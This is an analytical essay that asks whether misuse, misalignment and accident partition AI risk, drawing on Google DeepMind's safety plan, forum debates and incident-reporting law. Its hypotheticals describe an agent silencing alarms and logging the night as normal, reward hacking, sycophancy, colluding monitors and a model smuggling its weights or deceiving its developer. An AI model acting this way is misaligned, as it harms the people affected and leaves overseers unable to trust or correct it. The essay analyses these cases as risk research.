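# Do misuse, misalignment and accident form a coherent partition of AI risk?

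## The three categories and what it takes to be a partition

Writers on AI risk often sort harms from AI into misuse, misalignment and accident. Roughly, misuse is harm that a person wanted, misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing something its makers did not want, and an accident is harm that nobody wanted. Researchers, companies and policy writers use these categories mostly to divide up their work. A hypothetical case shows why it is less clear that the categories also divide the harms themselves.

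A water company uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to run its pumps at night. An operator who is about to leave her job tells the agent to cut the electricity bill as far as it can, and turns off the requirement for human approval of each change. The low-pressure alarms keep restarting the pumps, so the agent silences them and logs the night as normal. Part of a town has no water for two days, and a patient on home dialysis dies.

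The same dry taps could fall under any of the three categories. If the operator hoped for something like this, it was misuse. If the agent silenced the alarms because they kept it from meeting its target, and its developer had trained it not to do such things, it looks like misalignment. If the operator only wanted a lower bill and the agent misread the alarms as a sensor fault, most people would call it an accident.

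The developer needs the label to know what to fix. If an operator sabotaged the system, the fix is tighter control over who can switch off approvals. If the agent worked around its instructions, the fix is different training, along with monitoring that assumes the agent may be untrustworthy. If a sensor was misread, the fix is more testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable future systems, also groups risks by the mitigations they share.

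To determine fault, a court would ask what the operator intended and whether the operator, the company or the developer had been careless. Calling the event an "accident" doesn't settle whether anyone was careless. Rohin Shah made a similar point in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

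Under some laws, whether anyone has to report the event to a regulator may depend on the label. The EU's AI Act ties its reporting deadlines to the harm, regardless of the operator's motive: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). California's SB 53, which covers the most capable ("frontier") models, has a trigger for cases where loss of control of such a model causes death or injury. If a frontier model ran the pumps, the misalignment version of the night would probably qualify under that clause, while the version in which the agent did just what a saboteur asked probably would not.

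### The definitions

Grace (2020) states definitions of all three categories in *Misalignment and misuse*. In misuse, "the bad outcomes were wanted by the people involved". In misalignment, they "were wanted by AI (and not by its human creators)". In an accident, they were "not wanted by those in power but happened anyway due to error". Grace states these definitions to criticize them, using the example of a businessman who knowingly buys a profitable AI system that will help to ruin the distant future.

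All three definitions depend on who wanted the outcome, but one refers to "the people involved", another to the AI, and the third to "those in power". Only the definition of accident also requires an error. So the scheme has no category for an outcome that nobody wanted and that came about without anyone making an error.

A tighter wording closes that gap. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally brings about with an AI system. Misalignment is harm that arises because the AI system acts on aims or reasons its developers would reject. Accident is harm that neither a person nor the AI system aimed at. But the last two definitions overlap. If the agent silenced the alarms to hit its target, for reasons its developer would reject but without aiming to cut off anyone's water, then what happened that night was both misalignment and an accident. An event that meets more than one definition is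 a mixed case, and this one could happen in ordinary circumstances.

### How the scheme grew

The word "accident" used to cover most of what people now call misalignment. In its 2015 report *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, named intentional misuse and catastrophic accidents among the dangers. The text on Coefficient Giving's site recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that grow beyond human control, for its attention to "a particular kind of accident risk". Karnofsky's 2016 post for the foundation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, divided the risks into "misuse risks", "accident risks" and "other risks" such as job losses from automation. He counted a mismatch between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify as an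 accident risk, though it is close to a textbook description of misalignment.

The same usage reached machine learning researchers in June 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other errors of implementation. For example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its vision so that it finds none. It might also put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies. Amodei and colleagues counted both as accidents. Most writers today would classify the first, which they call reward hacking, as misalignment and the second as an accident.

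Policy writers adopted the split between accident and misuse, which by 2019 had become "a prevailing approach in the field", according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They used misuse to mean people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accident to mean harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They wrote that the misuse label suggests addressing a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while the accident label suggests addressing an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Their purpose was to argue for a further class, structural risk, which comes from incentives, competition or interaction and which changing one actor's behaviour would not remove.

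Grace's 2020 list makes misalignment a separate class, and accident has since become less prominent as a category. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, name misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as the three kinds of cause. They include accidents only as a "risk amplifier" that makes the other kinds more likely and more severe. There is also no settled list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier divisions with two, three, four and six classes. One of them has two pathways, one for misaligned AI and the other for accidents and misuse together. Within about a decade, then, "accident" has included misalignment, been a separate class from it, and been grouped with misuse. Anyone who compares counts of "accidents" from different sources should check which meaning each source uses.

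### What a partition requires

A partition divides a collection into classes so that every member falls into exactly one. Misuse, misalignment and accident partition all harms from AI when every harm belongs to at least one of the three classes and none belongs to more than one.

An event may or may not meet each of the definitions of misuse, misalignment and accident, which gives eight possible combinations (2 × 2 × 2). In a partition, every event meets exactly one definition, so only three of the eight can occur. If an event meets none, the scheme is incomplete. The other four combinations are the mixed cases, where an event meets two or all three definitions.

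Ordinary classifications can fail in both ways. Dividing vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish leaves out frogs. In *Logical division*, an encyclopedia article on the traditional rules for dividing a class into subclasses, Frické gives the example of dividing magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical. A mathematics magazine belongs to two of these categories, because mathematics is one of the sciences.

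One of those rules is that each division should have a single basis. Frické repeats an old logic book's example of a division of men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. The list mixes nationality with occupation, so a French artist belongs to it twice. If there happened to be no French artists, those two classes would not overlap, but that could change. The London Education Classification made the same mistake when it sorted the people being educated into teenager, adult, older person, parent and housewife. A single basis protects exclusivity because one can tell without inspecting the cases that the classes will not overlap.

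"Who wanted the harm?" can have two true answers, even though it seems to be a single basis for classification. A list of nationalities has the same problem, because a person with two passports belongs under two headings. If the operator wanted the town to go dry and the agent was also pursuing some end its developer would reject, asking the question more carefully will not produce one answer.

Gaps in a classification are easier to fix than overlaps. Frické describes the usual fix, which is to add a final class called "everything else" for whatever the other classes leave out. Accident comes close to being such a class, since it is defined mostly by the absence of any person or AI system aiming at the harm. This helps the three categories cover more cases, but calling something an accident does little to identify its cause. If pumps stop, for example, an investigator who learns that nobody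 wanted them to stop still doesn't know what to repair.

### Four tests

People who design taxonomies want more than a partition. Howard and Longstaff's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998) lists six properties of a good taxonomy of computer attacks: mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. It adds that any taxonomy is an approximation and will probably fall short on some of them. Four tests are enough for the AI categories. We can drop "accepted" because the categories are already popular, and merge "unambiguous" with "repeatable" because they mean much the same thing in practice.

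1. Coverage: does every case fall into at least one category?
2. Exclusivity: does every case fall into at most one?
3. Consistent application: do different people, given the same case, choose the same category?
4. Usefulness: does knowing the category help anyone choose a remedy, meaning a change that prevents harm of that kind?

A classification can have largely exclusive categories and still not be very useful. Howard and Longstaff considered a scheme that sorts attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Many attacks fit exactly one of the three, but Howard and Longstaff judged that so few categories give only limited insight.

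It is at least as common for a classification to be useful without being a partition. Read observed in *Logic* that gardeners are usually content to sort plants into trees, shrubs, flowers, grasses and weeds. These categories overlap, since a rose is both a shrub and a flower, and they leave out plants such as the cabbage. The list still helps a gardener decide what to prune, mow or pull up, and Read's point was that which resemblances matter depends on the purpose. Shah and colleagues defend their own risk areas in a similar way. They say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and for a mixed case they suggest starting with the mitigations from each area involved.

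So a proof that the three categories overlap would not settle whether to keep them. Overlap does little harm if everyone records a mixed case under both categories. Inconsistent application is more damaging, because one investigator at the water company might retrain the agent while another, reading the same log, only revokes the operator's password. How often this happens would have to be measured, but people who keep incident records already expect it. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a set of 487 records about AI agents, flags those in which the agent's causal role is ambiguous.

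### Risks and events, causes and harms

Some of the disagreement about the categories comes from using them both to classify risks in advance and to classify events afterwards.

Whoever writes a risk scenario decides the characters' motives. A story about a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is misuse because the writer made the character a terrorist. The investigator at the water company has a log file and an operator who denies everything, and must make an attribution, a judgement of which person, system or condition caused the event. Mixed cases are also easier to handle before an incident, because a developer can prepare for misuse and misalignment together without deciding which will occur. Partly for this reason, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their categories in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* from 695 documented incidents. They argue that categories drawn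 from threat models describe what a system might do, which is not the same as the breakdowns that recur in use.

Coverage also means something different in the two jobs. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. They note that a warning written before an incident can name only a kind of harm, so the result depends on how finely one divides the kinds. With 24 types of risk, half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The share fell to 42% with seven broad domains, and to 26% when any AI harm counted as a match. Coarse categories cover almost anything but carry less information. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be exclusive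 and exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative.

The other distinction is between causes and harms. Misuse, misalignment and accident are kinds of cause. Discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury are kinds of harm, and a death from lack of water is the same harm whatever the operator intended. Sidhu and colleagues find both sorts of scheme in use and see no conflict between them, because one classifies causes and the other classifies harms. A single list that contains both breaks the rule of a single basis. SB 53's list of reportable incidents does this. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, and also any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The first clause names a cause and the second an outcome, so a theft of weights that led to mass deaths could meet both. This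 overlap hardly matters for a reporting law, since either clause obliges the developer to report, but someone counting incidents by type could count the same theft twice.

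## The case for keeping the categories

The best argument for keeping misuse, misalignment and accident as categories is that they help developers decide which safeguards to build. Harms with the same kind of cause tend to need the same safeguards, so sorting risks by cause also organizes much of the work of protecting against them. Overlap between the categories is a nuisance when counting incidents, but it matters less for this decision.

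At the water company, tighter control over who can switch off approvals might stop a saboteur, but it would not change how the agent was trained. Shah and colleagues use the same reasoning in Google DeepMind's plan, so they define their risk areas by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by domains such as hacking.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

The plan has four areas. Shah and colleagues name a driver for each, meaning the main thing that produces the risk.

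| Area | What happens | Driver | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Training the model to refuse, restricting access, monitoring use, securing the model's weights |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Better oversight in training, then monitoring the system and limiting what it can reach |
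| Mistakes | A short run of outputs does harm that the system did not know it would do | The real world is complex | More capable systems, staged deployment, automatic checks on actions, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | New norms and institutions, mostly specific to each risk |

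"Mistakes" is roughly what other writers mean by accidents. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the area "accidents" in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the plan. The structural area follows the class that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019. The word "short" separates mistakes from structural harms. A mistake happens before its surroundings have had time to change much, while a structural harm builds up over a period in which people could in principle have stepped in.

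The drivers matter because an adversary looks for whatever the tests missed. In the plan's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. No adversary is involved, so engineers can learn roughly how often this will happen by testing the agent on a realistic range of grid conditions. The same kind of test is much less reassuring about a hacker, who will try thousands of unusual requests until one works, or about a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

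When a risk involves an adversary, the developer's protections depend on where that adversary is. To prevent misuse, the developer puts barriers between the user and the model's dangerous abilities. For misalignment, it first tries to train a model that doesn't need barriers, then puts barriers between the model and everything it could damage, as it would with an untrusted employee.

One objection is that the plan's lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment look alike. Both include monitoring, access limits, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Daniel Filan raised this with Samuel Albanie, one of the plan's core contributors, in AXRP's episode 45, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). Albanie agreed that attacking a system to test its robustness is useful in general, but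 gave "know your customer" checks as an example of a safeguard that works only for misuse. These checks, like those a bank runs, use a person's history in the outside world as evidence of their intentions, and a misaligned model has no such history. Filan answered that controlling an AI system's access is a bit like a customer check. Albanie accepted that the access part is similar, though the evidence for trusting someone isn't.

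Albanie's reply seems right, and the "monitoring" in the two rows of the table also involves different engineering work. To catch misuse, a developer can use one AI model to flag suspicious requests to another. When watching for misalignment, the developer also has to allow for the possibility that the monitor is misaligned and doesn't report what it detects, which Shah and colleagues discuss as collusion.

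However, the argument does not extend to every kind of safety work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists methods for finding and assessing risks, including threat modelling, audits and rewards for people who report flaws. It presents most of these as useful for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks alike. A developer could therefore hire auditors without using the categories, which help mainly with the later choice of what to build.

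### When the areas mix

Shah and colleagues do not claim that their categories form a partition, and they would combine the safeguards from each area for mixed cases. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. Training the model to have acceptable goals might prevent the attempt, and so might limiting how many people can access the weights on their own.

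This approach is reasonable, but Shah and colleagues do not test it. Combining two sets of safeguards could leave a gap if each set relies on the other threat being absent. Security against thieves may rely on there being no insider who helps them, and controls on an untrusted model may rely on it having no human accomplice. Neither condition holds in the smuggling case. Shah and colleagues do say that future work should look at mitigations specific to such combinations.

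On AXRP, Filan pointed out a more common overlap. If misalignment means knowingly doing harm against the developer's intent, then a model that recognises a hacker's request as harmful and helps anyway is both misused and misaligned. The short definition doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative. Albanie conceded the point and said the areas are mainly useful for organising mitigations. The overlap is harmless for that purpose, because teaching the model to refuse addresses the problem whichever category it is put in. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted to publish separate totals for misuse and misalignment.

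The gap in coverage is a different kind of problem, because misuse and misalignment, as the plan defines them, both require harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a criminal group trains its own model to run frauds, the model does what both its user and its developer intend, so the case isn't misuse, misalignment or a mistake. A company can leave this case out of a plan for its own models, since it isn't going to design safeguards against itself, but a government has to account for it.

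### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on whether the system did harm "knowingly", and it is far from obvious what an AI system knows. Shah and colleagues adopt a deliberately wide notion of knowledge, which takes in the training process as well as the finished model. They then replace the question about knowledge with one about reasons:

1. Identify the factor that explains the harmful output.
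2. Ask whether the system could in principle have predicted that factor. If so, the factor must be present somewhere in the model or its training, and it is an *intrinsic* reason. If it lies in the outside environment, it is *extrinsic*.
3. If the reason is intrinsic, ask whether the designers would endorse it. If they would not, the behaviour is misaligned.
4. If the reason is extrinsic, and the user didn't want the harm, the output is a mistake.

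It is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect the factor, even if the system cannot put it into words. Intrinsic reasons are either wrong inputs to training, such as a reward for the wrong thing, or flawed cognition, such as a goal that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues admit that these two kinds may not separate cleanly.

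Two of their examples fall on the extrinsic side. In the first, an assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. Nothing in the model or its training could have revealed the funeral, so the joke is a mistake. In the second, a system is asked to design a new chemical compound and produces one with destructive properties that the system did not foresee. They compare the compound to ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The harm could be enormous, but this is also a mistake because the harm comes from the chemistry and not from the system.

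The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons is useful because it marks where one kind of safeguard stops working, as a distinction in this scheme should. Shah and colleagues base their approach to misalignment on what they call informed oversight. If overseers knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and approved only outputs that deserved approval, they would have ruled out misalignment. They would still not have stopped the compound, because they would have found nothing in the system to object to. To stop it, they would need a sealed laboratory and a small first batch.

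### Loan decisions and sycophancy

The harder cases are those that Shah and colleagues count as misalignment although few people would say the system knows anything. In their first scenario, a system that helps decide on loans rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups, because part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. The reason is inside the model, and the designers would not endorse it, so by the definition this is misalignment.

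Shah and colleagues' definition clearly classes the biased loan model as misaligned, but the model doesn't fit the category's driver because it is not an adversary in any useful sense. Its bias isn't hidden. A bank can find it by comparing refusal rates between groups, and such ordinary testing is the standard protection against mistakes. Limiting the model's access as if it were an untrusted employee would add very little. Shah and colleagues do say that misalignment is easier to identify when the system has no long-term goal. But their definition still groups the loan model with systems that deliberately deceive their overseers, and this counts against the scheme on its own terms because the two need different safeguards.

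Other loan cases are unclear even under the definition. Suppose a bank's records show more missed payments in one group because the bank used to charge that group higher interest. A model trained on the records learns a real pattern that resulted from unfair treatment. This is probably misalignment, because wrong training data counts as an intrinsic reason. But the data is wrong because of a fact about the outside world that neither the model nor the records contain, which sounds extrinsic.

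Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows why it is useful to distinguish misalignment from mistakes. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether they liked it. The model's assessment agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. The likely cause is that human raters tended to reward answers that matched their own opinions during training. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues list more capable systems as a major part of the cure. Greater capability would only make a sycophantic model better at guessing what the user thinks, so calling sycophancy a mistake would suggest the wrong remedy.

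Even here, the reason for the output and the reason for the harm can differ. Agreeing with a user about an essay does little damage, but agreeing that the user can safely stop taking a medicine may do a great deal, and the user may not have mentioned the illness. The reason for agreeing is then intrinsic, while the reason the agreement was dangerous is extrinsic, as in the funeral example. Shah and colleagues evidently mean the reason for the output, since otherwise sycophancy would fall into different risk areas depending on the user.

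Their present-day example of a mistake is harder to classify. An AI system treated a sarcastic remark as serious advice and recommended adding glue to a pizza so that the cheese would stick. Unlike the funeral, the sarcasm was in the text, so a better system could have spotted it. Whether this system "could in principle" have predicted it depends on how much improvement one allows for. Researchers could look for a trace of the sarcasm in the model's internal activity, but finding one would show only that the information was present, not that it affected the answer.

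The water company's investigator would face the same difficulty. An agent that takes a low-pressure alarm for a sensor fault seems to have made a mistake. But if a second gauge in the same log confirmed the pressure drop, the agent had the information it needed, and the investigator would have to find out why that information had no effect. So the distinction works well for harms that nobody could have foreseen from inside the system, and for bad training incentives that researchers can identify. It works least well when a system had the relevant information and failed to use it, which must be a large share of everyday failures.

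### How dangerous are mistakes?

Google DeepMind's plan leaves mistakes out of its detailed work. Shah and colleagues consider it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm", for two reasons. Where attacks are a plausible threat, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop honest errors. Where errors are the main worry, as in industrial safety, engineers already take precautions that keep severe harm rare, and these should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones.

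They support this mostly by argument. They cite work on safety engineering and describe a data centre cooling system that checks each AI action before carrying it out, but they give no accident rates. They make exceptions for research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it, as with the compound, and for military use, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risk.

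The first reason holds only where someone has built the defences. It does not help with the compound, because a trusted laboratory using a legitimate tool has no attacker to keep out. The second reason assumes that AI errors resemble human errors, which Bengio and colleagues give grounds to doubt. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself, and agents that share an underlying model may all fail in the same way at the same time, although evidence of this from deployed systems was limited when they wrote. Reviewing research published before December 2025, they found that no combination of methods ensured the reliability that critical domains require. AI systems have improved a good deal since then, but that finding is a reason not to be confident that standard precautions will be enough.

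The claim that human error rarely causes severe harm also depends heavily on the word "severe". Shah and colleagues reserve it for harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, and they acknowledge that this high bar partly explains why such harm is so rare. They compare the way an AI system might lose important context between the parts of a large task to the *Challenger* disaster, in which upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough. That disaster killed seven people, which is far below their bar, as is the death at the water company. Their claim may well justify one company's focus on misuse and misalignment, but it gives an incident investigator no reason to treat accidents as the minor category.

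### How laws and official reports divide AI risks

Official bodies do not agree on whether to sort by cause. Bengio and colleagues sort by cause under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cover both unreliable systems and loss of control, so most accidents and most misalignment share a heading, much as they did when "accident" meant both. Like Google DeepMind's researchers, Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, they include sycophancy, which Google DeepMind's researchers classify differently, under malicious use because their section on manipulation covers unintended influence as well as deliberate propaganda. They also include the possibility that someone deliberately directs an AI system to escape human control under malfunctions.

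The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts risks mainly by domain. It names four that signatories with the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is close to a cause. The other three could each involve a malicious user or a misaligned system, so a company following the code still has to ask whose intent it is guarding against before it can choose a safeguard.

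The EU's AI Act sorts incidents by harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "serious incident", which covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

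A discriminatory loan system could meet the third condition whether its bias came from misalignment, a mistake or a manager's instructions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents by a similar list of harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the OECD's incident records to give each type of harm as a share of all harm labels. Counting labels instead of incidents is a simple way to handle overlap, provided that readers don't mistake the shares for percentages of incidents.

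Sorting by harm suits a reporting duty because people usually discover the harm before its cause. When the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure runs out, a water company knows that the taps are dry but may not know whether the operator intended this. If the duty depended on the cause, the company could delay its report until it had settled that question, or choose the answer that exempted it from reporting.

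California's SB 53 combines the two approaches, as its clauses on stolen weights and catastrophic harm show. Another clause comes closer to naming a cause. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but no one need have been harmed. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition, replacing an earlier draft that relied on thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

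The deception clause is narrow. The water company's agent logged a bad night as normal, but if that misled only the company and not the developer, the clause would not apply. Still, the clause requires a report while there is time to prevent the harm, which the AI Act's list of harms can't do. To write such a clause, legislators have to describe the behaviour that worries them, and here they have described a form of misalignment.

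## The case that negligence and competition fall between the categories

One quite likely version of the night at the water company fits none of the three categories well. The operator has nothing against the town. She has heard that the agent sometimes silences alarms, but her manager wants a smaller electricity bill and a neighbouring utility has already cut its own, so she turns off the approvals and hopes nothing goes wrong. Calling this "misuse" implies that she meant harm, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have known. Whether this is a gap in the scheme depends partly on what "accident" means and partly on whether one thinks disasters have a single responsible party.

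### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that discussions of misuse and accident tend to focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. The causal chain is often much longer, and it may be better to intervene at an earlier step.

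Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking train timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. In their AI example, a country fears that its rivals could use AI to find its hidden nuclear missiles. It might strike first in a crisis because it no longer trusts its ability to strike back, and the war that followed might not involve any AI systems.

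These are structural risks, meaning that changing one actor's behaviour would not remove them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

This objection is mostly to how people habitually use the accident category, since its definition allows an investigator to trace a crash back to a budget decision. But the railway and missile examples challenge the categories themselves, because they involve no misuse and no malfunction at any step.

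### Bob's business

Grace objects that even the last step can belong to more than one category. In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. Their real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put all the resources in the universe towards that, leaving a worthless future. Grace thinks Bob would probably buy the system without hesitating, just as businesses run petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be a catastrophe in a few centuries.

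| Grace's definition | What fits | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: the people involved wanted the bad outcome | Bob foresaw it and preferred it to a good future in which his business did worse | He wanted a thriving business, and the ruined future was a side effect he accepted |
| Misalignment: the AI wanted it and its creators did not | The outcome satisfies the systems' values | Nothing, as long as the makers didn't want it too |
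| Accident: those in power did not want it, and it happened through error | The makers or legislators may have erred in leaving the choice to Bob | Bob got what he paid for, and the systems got what they aimed at |

The case meets the definition of misalignment. It meets the definition of misuse only if knowingly accepting a side effect counts as wanting it. Grace leans towards counting it, but the case probably isn't misuse under the tighter wording, which requires a person to bring about the harm intentionally. It is an accident only from the point of view of people who took no part in the decision.

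Grace concludes that it may make no sense to ask whose values an outcome came from. Bob and the AI systems "chose it together" at the expense of everyone else, and the choice required both a misuser and a misaligned AI. Strictly, it required many people like Bob. If one of them had scruples, his competitors would still buy the system, so the case is also structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

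Grace calls this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange corner case. This prediction rests mainly on the comparison with climate change. Even if it is wrong, the overlap matters for safeguards, because Google DeepMind's protections against misuse would not stop Bob. He would pass a customer check, since he is a paying customer with a clean record who wants the product to do what its makers sell it for. A tax or a ban might stop him.

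### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

In his 2023 forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, machine learning researcher David Krueger says he expects reckless and negligent deployment of AI, which he considers the default for any unregulated technology that can do large harm to third parties. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted that outcome, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, a description that fits Bob.

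Steven Byrnes, replying under Krueger's post, did not see how the word "accident" absolved anyone, because people get blamed for accidents all the time. His example was someone who closes their eyes for 20 seconds while driving, on a dare, and "accidentally" goes through the front door of an IKEA. President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also assigned a lot of blame. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, replied that people in road safety are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. They then discussed a child who breaks a vase and says it was an accident, which Byrnes took as a request for much less blame, though not necessarily none. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how much the word reduces blame.

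A better word was hard to find. When someone proposed "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was about other people. Rohin Shah thought "structural" excused more than "accident" did, because it suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without "structural", people would think developers only need to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

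To find out how much of the disagreement was about vocabulary, Byrnes also asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI's code did not specifically intend or want. Krueger would, for two reasons. People who say "accident" often reason as if it meant something nobody could have foreseen, so the replacement would cause confusion. The new phrase also still assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code" (AGI is AI with abilities as general as a human's), which restricts the risks one can describe. A clearer word would resolve the first objection, but no change of wording would settle the second, because it is about what causes disasters.

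Krueger and Byrnes disagreed less on that second question than it first seemed. Krueger added to his post that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that it was a poor one. Byrnes described a war in which each side's AI does what its generals ask and the crossfire kills everyone, which he would call neither misuse nor unintended behaviour by the AI. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome, so even the line between intended and unintended behaviour is less clear than it seems.

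Bensinger defended the distinction but wasn't attached to the words. He cared whether the developers intended the terrible thing the AI did. In a common kind of mixed case, someone tries to become a dictator with AI but fails to align it. He classed this as an accident, because what you wanted to do with the AI doesn't matter if you are completely unable to do it.

Labelling this case an accident is sensible for predicting what the AI will do but risky for deciding how to prevent harm. The label suggests that better alignment would have solved the problem, when an aligned system would have made its user a dictator. Keeping that person away from the system would have prevented both the accident and the dictatorship, and only the misuse label suggests that remedy.

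### Between intent and accident

Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) roughly ranks the terms lawyers use for this distinction. The right-hand column applies each term to the water company.

| Legal term | The person's relation to the harm | The operator |
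| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Sought it | Wanted the taps to run dry |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would follow as a side effect | Wanted a lower bill and knew the taps would run dry |
| Recklessness | Knew it might follow | Knew the taps might run dry and carried on |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | Never asked what the alarms were for |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Had no reason to expect trouble |

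Legal systems draw these lines in different places. On this ladder, misuse, under the tighter wording, is the top row. If "accident" means only the bottom row, as Krueger thinks it usually does, the three middle rows belong to neither category. Seb Farquhar, another commenter on Krueger's post, took Krueger to mean that much of the danger comes from events that are negligent but unintended, which would fall between accident and misuse.

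Defining an accident as any harm that neither a person nor an AI system aimed at closes the gap, because the category then includes the lower four rows. But it also puts an operator who knew that the taps would run dry in the same category as one who had no way of knowing, and the two need different remedies. The threat of a penalty may deter the first operator, while the second might have needed better information or a more thoroughly tested agent. The scheme can therefore either leave out recklessness and negligence or include them in a category too broad to be useful for choosing a remedy.

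The ladder also grades people and not events. Several people can contribute to one death, each from a different row.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. A human operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

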